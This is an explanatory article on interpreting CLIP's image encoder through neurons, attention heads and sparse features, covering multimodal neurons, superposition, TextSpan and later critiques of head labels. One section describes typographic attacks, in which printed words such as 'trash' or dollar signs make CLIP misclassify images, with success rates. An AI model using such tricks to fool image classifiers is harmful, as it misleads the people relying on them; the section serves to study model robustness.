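# Describing CLIP's image encoder by attention heads and sparse features instead of neurons

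## What is CLIP, and what was claimed about its neurons?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI announced in early 2021. Each CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space, called the joint space, where the vectors can be compared to measure how well a picture and a sentence match. To explain how the image encoder works, researchers have to choose which parts of it to describe. The first detailed study examined single neurons and reported that some of them respond to the same person or thing in photographs, drawings and written words. Later studies examined attention heads or sparse features, which are directions that a second network learns from CLIP's activations. Whether concepts seem more clearly separated in these newer units, and whether that counts against using neurons,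 depends largely on exactly what the first study claimed.

### Training and the joint space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, which kept common subjects from dominating the dataset.

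CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption, which is hard because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. A contrastive objective is easier because the model only has to match each image to its caption as a whole. Switching to this objective from a simplified form of word prediction made learning about four times as efficient.

Training runs in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. The encoders produce $N$ image vectors and $N$ text vectors, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image $I$ with every text $t$:

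$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

This number is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles; their lengths play no part. Of the $N^2$ pairings only $N$ are real. Training pushes the similarity of those up and that of the other $N^2-N$ down. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

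$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how sharply the probabilities are concentrated on the best match. The loss depends only on the two output vectors and doesn't directly reward an internal unit for representing a single concept, so researchers have to examine the units to find out whether any do.

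A trained CLIP model can sort images into a set of classes without being trained on that task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. In effect, the text encoder generates the weights of a linear classifier from the class names. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

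### ResNets and vision transformers

Radford's team trained eight models, five with a ResNet as the image encoder and three with a vision transformer. The word "neuron" refers to different things in these two types of encoder.

A ResNet is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each location. A nonlinearity called ReLU then sets negative values to zero. A neuron in a ResNet is one of these channels. An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging its final channels over all locations. CLIP's ResNets instead use attention pooling, a single attention layer that weights some locations more than others and outputs one vector.

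In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues dropped convolutions and applied a transformer, until then mostly a tool for language, directly to a sequence of image patches. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write out the steps for CLIP. The encoder cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, maps each patch linearly to a vector and adds a vector for its position. To these image tokens it adds one more learned vector, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and serves as the output at the end. The tokens then pass through $L$ layers, each with an attention step and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step:

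$$\hat Z^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}) + \hat Z^{l}$$

Here $Z$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. The plus signs are important because they mean that each layer adds to the running vector, called the residual stream, and never replaces it. After the last layer, a matrix $P$ projects the class token's vector into the joint space.

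Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For the class token, a head computes a weight for every token (the weights sum to one), multiplies each token by the head's own matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream. Multiplying that sum by $P$ gives the head contribution, a vector in the joint space that one can compare with text vectors.

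The MLP processes each token separately. It maps the token linearly to a layer of hidden units, applies a nonlinearity (GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU), and maps the result back. Each hidden unit is a neuron. Its activation $p$ multiplies a fixed vector $w$, and the MLP adds $p\,w$ to the residual stream.

A coordinate of the residual stream is not a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with the idea of a privileged basis. If you apply an invertible linear transformation to a vector such as a word embedding, and undo it in the weights that come next, the model computes the same thing with different coordinates. So there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual units but doesn't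 guarantee that they will.

### The multimodal neurons

In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported artificial neurons with the same property in CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4, a ResNet with roughly four times the compute of a ResNet-50.

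To examine a neuron, they searched a dataset for the images that activate it most. They also used feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. They rendered English words as pictures and recorded which ones the neuron responds to. For a few neurons, they also collected hundreds of images at every level of activation and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations.

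Neuron 244 of RN50-x4 became the best-known case. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". For comparison, the article shows a person detector from InceptionV1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawn faces or text. Neuron 244 is also broad, responding to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics in a language model more than to detectors of a single object.

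They most thoroughly examined a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied. They labelled about 650 images and found that over 90% of those that activate the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations relate to Trump. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activate it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produce activations well below zero, which a follow-up with twenty new images from a web search confirmed. The article's appendix points out that these plots show precision, not recall. We can learn from them what a strong activation means, but much less about how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the neuron.

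Someone who labels a neuron from its top images alone can miss most of what it responds to. One neuron for a part of Africa, for example, responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength activations are far more common, and they seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

To see how typical the clear cases are, the authors sampled 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts (a monosemantic neuron responds to one), and the authors could not interpret the remaining 6%. These figures are better read as a first estimate, because the sample was small and the people who proposed the interpretation also graded it.

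The meanings of the polysemantic neurons often shared something superficial, frequently spelling. For example, one neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues called such concepts "conjoined". They could not rule out coincidence, but suggested that the overlap might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or that it might help to fit more concepts into the layer.

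These findings all concern ResNets, while most later work studies CLIP's vision transformers, partly for a technical reason. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) explains that a ResNet also has residual additions, but a ReLU follows each one. The output is therefore not a plain sum of the layers' contributions, and methods that rely on such a sum do not apply. The neurons originally studied also come directly before the pooling layer, close to the output, while a vision transformer has MLP neurons in every layer. A finding about one kind of neuron is therefore evidence about the other kind only by analogy.

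### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, writing the name in an image might have the same effect as showing the thing. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed testing this. A typographic attack adds a written word to an image so that CLIP names the word instead of the object. In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP's top guess for a picture of a chihuahua is "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" printed over the picture eight times, the top guess is "pizza", at 83.7%.

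To measure how often this works, the team printed words at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet images. They classified the images with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's activations, and counted an attack as successful if the intended class ranked first. "Trash" made the probe classify 95.4% of the images as waste containers, "shark" 62.2% as great white sharks, and "meow" 46.5% as Siamese cats. Each attack changed under 9% of the pixels. Handwritten labels on real objects often work too.

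The attack's closest link to neurons is in how the researchers found some of the words. They looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to text and found one that responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and strings of dollar signs. OpenAI's post accompanying the article describes the attack as forcing this finance neuron to fire so that the model mistakes a dog for a piggy bank. The dollar signs succeeded on 36.4% of the images. The researchers found other attack words, such as "pizza" and "rifle", by trying short class names, without examining any neuron. The experiment changed the images but did not directly manipulate the neuron. It therefore shows convincingly that written words affect the output, but not whether they do so through that one neuron or through many parts of the network at once.

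### What activates a neuron, and where a concept is stored

The same gap between claims about activation and claims about storage appears throughout the study. The claim that pictures, drawings and written names of Spider-Man activate neuron 244 is different from the claim that neuron 244 is the unit where the model stores the concept of Spider-Man. A phrase like "the Spider-Man neuron" can easily lead readers from the first claim to the second.

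There is good evidence that the closely studied neurons activate for their concepts, and anyone with the model can check this by showing it more images. It is harder to establish that a neuron stores a concept, because that requires knowing what the rest of the network does. Some results do suggest storage. A linear classifier that used an average of only three neurons per ImageNet class had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few inputs. Raising an emotion neuron's activation while the model processed a blank image also increased the match with the corresponding emotion word. This shows that the neuron can move the output in the expected direction, but not that it is the only place, or even the main one, where the emotion is stored.

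There is also evidence against storage in single neurons, much of it from the same researchers. Goh and colleagues state that the vast majority of people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own, and that combinations of neurons represent them. The same holds for many emotions, such as "bored", which came out as roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". OpenAI reported that CLIP often recognizes photographs of San Francisco, but its researchers could not find a neuron for the city. They guessed that the activations might encode it as a direction or in some more complicated shape. They therefore claimed that one neuron stores one concept only for a limited set of prominent concepts.

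*Zoom In* (2020), by an overlapping group that included Olah and Cammarata, had already proposed that the basic units of a network are directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and that a single neuron is just the convenient case. One reason for the proposal was neurons like one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization of that neuron produces whiskers and shiny metal separately, so the neuron is not responding to something that cats and cars share.

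The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If the network uses these almost perpendicular directions, each active concept interferes slightly with the others, which is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

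Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, so observing a polysemantic neuron does not by itself confirm it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, later found that neurons in CLIP's vision transformers tend to combine unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

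If superposition holds in CLIP, the direction for Spider-Man would have components on many neurons, including neuron 244. That neuron would respond to Spider-Man in every medium, as reported, but it would be only one of the places where the model stores him.

### Three senses of "cross-modal"

Researchers also use "multimodal" and "cross-modal" for different properties, and a unit can have one of them without the others.

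Goh's team called a neuron in the image encoder "multimodal" if it responds to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same thing, as neuron 244 does. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) still defines multimodal neurons this way. These responses occur entirely within the image encoder, which receives the written name as pixels.

A unit may also be *aligned with text*, meaning that its contribution to the image representation points along the embedding of a text that describes it. The outputs of one attention head in a CLIP vision transformer vary mainly along the directions of "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so Gandelsman and colleagues labelled it "Shapes". The head could have this property without responding to the written word "triangle". Goh's team similarly searched for the text that best matches each of their emotion neurons, and for the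 "shocked" neuron they found strings containing "omg!" and "shocked". They considered alignment with the text encoder less interesting, since the training objective should produce it anyway.

In the last sense, *shared by both encoders*, a feature is active for image embeddings and for the embeddings of matching captions. For example, a sparse feature might be active for the embeddings of both a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog on a beach". A neuron in the image encoder cannot meet this criterion, because captions never go through the image encoder. The criterion requires a unit that researchers can compute from either kind of embedding, such as a sparse feature learned in the joint space.

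## How can CLIP's image representation be split into attention heads and labelled with text?

Finding where CLIP stores a concept requires an account of the whole network. In a vision transformer, the final image vector is the sum of what the layers added to the residual stream, so one can calculate how much each part contributes. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote out this sum in 2023 and used CLIP's own text encoder to describe the attention heads. ViT-L-14, the model they examined most closely, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 384.

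### Writing the output as a sum

The class token ends up with its starting vector plus everything that the layers added to it. The matrix $P$, which projects the result into the joint space, is linear, so one can apply it to each addition separately:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_{cls}$$

The subscript "cls" selects the class token's vector. The first sum is what the attention layers add, and the second is what the MLPs add. Each term is a component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the output without passing through later layers.

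An attention layer's addition is also a sum, over its heads and over the tokens. With $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ for the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ for the head's own matrix, it reads:

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Multiplying one of these terms by $P$ gives $c_{i,l,h}$, the part of the image representation that comes from token $i$ by way of that head. Adding up the tokens gives the head contribution:

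$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

The dot product of the image vector with a text vector is the sum of its parts' dot products with that text vector. So $\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$ is the head's direct contribution to the image's match with text $t$, before the dot product is divided by the vectors' lengths to get a cosine similarity.

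Adding up the same terms over layers and heads, but not over tokens, gives a contribution for each image patch. Comparing these contributions with the text "An image of a dog" produces a heatmap of the patches that make the image match the text. Gandelsman and colleagues turned such heatmaps into outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet images. This method classified 75.2% of the pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. Heatmaps can also be made for a single head. In a head that responds to places, the contribution along the direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France" comes from the patches that show the Eiffel Tower.

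*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) points out that the token in the formula is the token as it enters the head, not the original image patch. By the late layers, earlier attention steps have already mixed information between tokens, so a location on these maps may not be where the information came from. The segmentation results suggest that tokens still mostly represent their own location, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

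The formulas so far leave out layer normalization, which many CLIP models apply just before $P$. It rescales a vector $x$ using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its coordinates, along with two learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ (and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero):

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} * x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\,\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

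This is not linear, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on $x$. The solution is to record both values while the model processes the image and then treat them as constants. The factor multiplying $x$ goes into $P$, and the term in brackets is divided equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. The sum is then exact for that image. However, the equal division is a convention, and the scale of each head's contribution depends on $\sigma$, which the other components help to determine. The normalization at the start of each layer needs no such treatment, because it changes the layer's input and the layer's output is still simply added to the sum.

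### Which layers add to the output directly

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation images. This removes only the part of the contribution that varies from image to image. They tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet before and after mean-ablating the direct effects of all MLPs at once.

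| Model | Original accuracy | Loss in percentage points | Accuracy without direct MLP effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 3.18 | 67.04% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 1.13 | 74.12% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 1.65 | 76.30% |

Most attention layers mattered just as little. Mean-ablating all but the last four hardly changed the accuracy, while ablating those four as well reduced it drastically. The 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 therefore supply most of what distinguishes one image from another in the output.

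Mean-ablation is a fairly mild test, though. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, kept only the attention heads and set everything else to zero. The average accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L across ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%, and its accuracy on SUN397, a scene dataset, fell from 74% to 59%. The difference from the mean-ablation results probably comes partly from the constant offset, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes, and partly from the choice of datasets. The heads still account for most of the performance, but the other components also matter on some tasks.

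The concentration in the last few layers also doesn't hold for all vision transformers. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated layers one after another, starting from the last. The accuracy of CLIP and of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, quickly dropped to zero. Models trained on ImageNet itself reached zero only after losing more than half of their layers, which suggests that they encode the same useful features many times.

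### Describing a head with TextSpan

A head contribution is a vector that changes from image to image, and the way it changes shows what the head distinguishes. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman's team devised, looks for a small set of texts whose directions capture as much of this change as possible. For contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ from $K$ images, with average $c_{\text{avg}}$, the variance that a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains is

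$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects a vector onto the space that the text vectors span. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that the directions have to come from a list of texts. Trying every possible set of texts would take far too long, so TextSpan chooses them one at a time:

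1. Collect the head's contributions for the $K$ images. Embed the candidate texts and project them onto the space that the contributions span.
2. For each text, compute its dot product with every contribution, and the variance of these $K$ numbers.
3. Keep the text with the highest variance.
4. Remove that text's direction from all the contributions and from all the other texts.
5. Return to step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

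A small example shows why step 4 matters. Suppose a head's contributions for three images are $(3,1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(0,-2)$, and the candidates are "red" at $(1,0)$, "large" at $(0,1)$ and "dark red" at $(0.8,0.6)$. The contributions average to zero, so the variance along each candidate is the mean of its squared dot products with the contributions.

| Text | Dot products, round 1 | Variance | Dot products, round 2 | Variance |
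|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 3, −3, 0 | 6 | (already chosen) | |
| "large" | 1, 1, −2 | 2 | 1, 1, −2 | 2 |
| "dark red" | 3, −1.8, −1.2 | 4.56 | 0.6, 0.6, −1.2 | 0.72 |

TextSpan chooses "red" first. Removing the "red" direction changes the contributions to $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-2)$ and shortens "dark red" to $(0,0.6)$. "Dark red" had the second-highest variance in the first round, but most of it came from the "red" direction. Its variance is now 0.72, compared with 2 for "large".

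One weakness of TextSpan is that other descriptions may fit a head just as well as the ones it returns. In the example, "red" and "large" together explain all the variance in the three contributions, which is 8, but "red" and "dark red" would too, because they span the same plane. In the second round the two remaining texts point the same way, and TextSpan picks "large" only because more of its vector is left.

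Basile and colleagues showed that TextSpan is nearly identical to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a 2006 signal-processing algorithm that approximates many signals with a few entries from a shared dictionary. One difference is that the older algorithm ranks entries by the total size of their dot products, whereas TextSpan ranks them by variance. The connection is useful mainly because the behaviour of matching pursuit methods is well known.

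For their main experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 candidate sentences that ChatGPT wrote when asked for short, general image characteristics. To check that the descriptions capture what the heads do, they chose 60 texts for each of the 64 late heads, replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto those texts, and mean-ablated everything else. ViT-L-14's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. Some of this loss must come from the ablations, since removing the MLPs' direct effects alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points.

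The figure of 72.77% is, by itself, weak evidence that the ChatGPT sentences fit the heads better than arbitrary directions do. A head contribution has 768 coordinates, but *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of each head's matrix in this model as 64. Each head can therefore write only into a 64-dimensional space, up to small corrections for biases and normalization. Sixty independent text directions, once projected onto that space, would cover almost all of it, more or less regardless of what the texts mean. Better evidence comes from comparing the sentences with other candidate pools. Gandelsman's team also ran TextSpan on 3,498 common English words and on 3,498 random vectors, and both gave lower accuracy than the ChatGPT sentences at every size the team tried, from 10 to 60 texts per head.

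### What the late heads respond to

For some heads, such as the shapes head described earlier, the first few texts clearly concern a single property. The table below gives more examples from Gandelsman and colleagues' results for ViT-L-14.

| Head | Some of the top descriptions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" | Colour |
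| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | Letters |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geographic location |
| Layer 22, head 2 | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" | Kind of place |
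| Layer 22, head 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves", "A photo taken in the summer" | Season |
| Layer 21, head 6 | "Photo taken in the Italian pizzerias", "thrilling motorsport race", "Urban street fashion" | Unclear |

The researchers tested the labels by retrieving images. In one version, they searched for the images whose head contribution best matches the head's top text, and the results did show what the text describes. In the other, they used no text at all. They took one image and searched for those with the most similar contribution from a given head. For the same starting picture, a colour head retrieved black-and-white objects and a counting head retrieved pictures of two objects. The second version is the more convincing, because the text pool cannot influence which images come back. Both rest on inspecting examples, however, and give no rate of success. (The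 team also used the place labels to decide which heads to remove so that a classifier would rely less on backgrounds.)

The counting head may be cross-modal in the same sense as Goh's multimodal neurons, responding to one concept across different depictions. Its top texts include both groups of people and pictures of numerals, and Basile and colleagues found that it also stands out on MNIST and SVHN, which contain handwritten digits and photographed house numbers respectively. But a head has many directions, and one might respond to quantities of things while another responds to numerals. Neither the labels nor the digit datasets show whether four people and the numeral 4 move the head's contribution in the same direction, which is what one would have to check to settle this.

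### Is a head a concept?

The season head responds to winter, spring, summer and autumn. If a neuron responded to all four, we could not tell from its activation which season it had detected, because the activation is a single number. A head adds a vector, which can be different for each season. A head with 60 text directions is therefore closer to a property with many values than to a single concept such as "winter". This also means that it makes little sense to ask whether a head is monosemantic in the same way as a neuron. The season head looks clearly monosemantic if we count "season" as one concept, but it is too broad to be the unit for "winter".

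Gentile and colleagues found good support for this view without using any images. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition to a head's matrix $W_{VO}$. This splits the matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, ordered by how strongly the head connects them. They project each writing direction into the joint space and describe it as a combination of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday terms. The algorithm chooses concepts by balancing how well they reconstruct the direction against how closely they relate to each other.

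In the season head, the strongest direction was labelled "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". In head 4 of layer 20, whose TextSpan descriptions include a pair of subjects and a trio of friends, one direction was labelled "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". In the location head of layer 21, one direction combined "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". In all three cases, the head's label names a property and the direction looks like one value of it. This is fairly strong confirmation of the head labels, because SITH uses only the weights and TextSpan uses only the head's outputs on ImageNet. However, the researchers selected these examples. The decomposition also forces the directions to be at right angles, and there is no particular reason why the directions for different seasons or colours should be.

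The number of dimensions that a head's outputs occupy depends on how it is estimated. Basile and colleagues compared two estimates using 80,000 ImageNet images. In the last layer of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, PCA needed about 60 components on average to explain 99% of a head's variance, while an estimator that allows for curved shapes gave about 19 dimensions. In the first layer, the two figures were about 33 and 20. The outputs of late heads therefore seem to lie on strongly curved surfaces. TextSpan describes these outputs with straight directions, so it may need many more texts than there are underlying factors.

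The same study found that the first principal component explains about half the variance of heads in the first layer, but only about a tenth in the late ones. Basile's team described this component alone with texts from the same pool and compared the result with TextSpan's description of the whole head. Their score is the number of standard deviations between the similarity of the two descriptions and the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the rest of the pool. It was 4.93 for the letters head, where the descriptions were nearly identical, and 0.02 for a head in layer 20 that they labelled "Scenery". Some heads thus have one dominant direction that accounts for the label, while in others the role is spread over many directions.

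ResiDual, the method after which Basile's team named their paper, puts these directions to use. It leaves the network unchanged except for multiplying each principal component of each unit by a learned weight:

$$\mathrm{RD}(X,\lambda) = \Phi^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(X-\mu)^{T}$$

Here $X$ is the unit's contribution, $\mu$ its mean, $\Phi$ its principal components and $\lambda$ the weights. Learning weights for the leading components of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L, using labelled images from each dataset, raised average accuracy on the ten datasets from 70% to 91%. Learning one weight per head reached 84%, as did reweighting the components of the final output. On the house numbers of SVHN, reweighting the output's components reached 64%, compared with 85% for the heads' components. Some of this advantage may come from having more weights to learn, about 13,200 compared with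 384 for whole heads and 768 for the output. Still, the results suggest that single heads contain useful distinctions that get blurred when the network adds everything together. They don't show that each component corresponds to a concept a person would recognize.

Heads in ViT-L-14 do not match properties one to one. A head can contain directions for several concepts, some of which also appear in other heads. At least four heads in layers 21 and 22 have top descriptions that are mainly about colours, and "An image with dogs" is among the top five texts for four heads in those layers.

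Balasubramanian and colleagues came to the same conclusion for other vision transformers. They studied DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, which have no text encoder, and therefore had to translate each component's contribution $c_i$ into CLIP's joint space. For each component they trained a linear map $f_i$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{T} f_i - I\rVert_F$$

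The first term makes the translated parts add up to approximately $z_{\text{CLIP}}$, CLIP's own vector for the image. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a direction that dominates a component still dominates after translation. To check the maps, they labelled DeiT's components with ImageNet class names using DeiT's own classifier, then again through CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the top ten names matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared one map. This count excludes near matches, but the low match rate is still a reason not to rely heavily on any single translated label.

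They found that many components encode the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. Individual components of Swin and MaxViT don't respond strongly to any feature, but they encode features well in combination. So instead of naming each component's role, they scored every pair of a component and a feature. The score is the correlation between the component's contribution and the full representation within the space of some example texts, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" for patterns.

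The evaluation compared the scores with how closely each component's ranking of images for the same texts matched CLIP's. Across five models, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for ordering components by their importance to a feature, and between 0.53 and 0.72 for ordering features by their importance to a component. The second correlation was lower in four of the five models. So the scores seem more reliable for finding the heads that matter most for a feature such as colour than for labelling a head by what it does.

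A small fraction of CLIP's attention heads can be enough for a given task, and some heads reduce performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing one head can improve CLIP's retrieval performance, while removing certain others lowers it by up to 3.7%. Basile and colleagues kept 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L, chosen by how well they correlate with the full output, and obtained an average accuracy of 71%, about the same as the whole model. Randomly chosen heads reached 33%.

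### Do the labels hold up?

TextSpan returns a list of texts for any head, even one with no coherent role. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that not every head captures a single property. They suggested that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack texts for its role, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. The findings of Balasubramanian's team on Swin and MaxViT make the last explanation quite plausible, at least for some models.

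The pool of texts also affects which roles the researchers could find for the heads. After seeing the first results, they asked ChatGPT for more examples of the patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This is a sensible way to describe those heads in more detail, but it also makes colour and letter descriptions more likely to be selected for other heads. A second pool of 28,767 sentences, written for the individual ImageNet classes, gave higher accuracy with few texts per head and similar accuracy with 60. We therefore cannot use accuracy to determine which pool describes the heads correctly.

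In *Pruning the Paradox*, the most direct test of the labels so far, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models and had ChatGPT name the property that each head's top five texts share. A text counted as fitting the name only if three other language models all agreed that it did. All five texts fit in 32.8% of the heads in the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION, the OpenCLIP version that Gandelsman's team had studied, and in 16.7% of the heads in OpenAI's ViT-B-32. The unclear head in the table above was named "Professions", and at most one of its texts fit.

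These percentages are low for a method meant to name heads. The strict rule makes them look worse, though, since another 29.7% of the heads in the LAION model had four fitting texts out of five. One of the researchers judged 100 descriptions by hand and agreed well with the language models (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.8).

A more serious problem is that some names are so vague that almost anything fits them, which makes the scores too generous. Head 5 of layer 21 in the LAION model got a perfect score under the name "Descriptive", but its top texts in Gandelsman and colleagues' tables include "Inquisitive facial expression", "A photograph of a big object" and "Burst of motion", which have nothing obvious in common. Heads named "Objects", "Subjects" and "Visual" also got perfect scores. The test also uses only texts, so it measures whether five descriptions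 belong together, not whether the head responds to images as the shared name suggests.

For each direction SITH had described, Gentile and colleagues retrieved the best-matching pictures from a collection of 12 million and had a vision-language model rate how well these fit the description. SITH scored consistently well in the last four layers and better than TextSpan, even when both used ConceptNet. They concluded that TextSpan's descriptions are too coarse to capture everything a head does. The comparison somewhat favours SITH because a single direction is easier to describe than a whole head, but that is also a reason to describe directions rather than heads.

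They also object that TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to compute them. Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with those on thirteen other datasets, including one of random pixels. Heads in the first layers had almost the same components on every dataset, but the similarity declined with depth. The components of the layer 22 head for colours, including greys and sepia, differed greatly between ImageNet and a set of black-and-white sketches of the same classes. One would expect this, since a head that distinguishes colour photographs from grey ones has little to distinguish when every image is grey. A label therefore describes what the head does *on a particular range of images*. SITH avoids this dependence by using only the weights, but it cannot be used to find which directions the head actually uses on real pictures.

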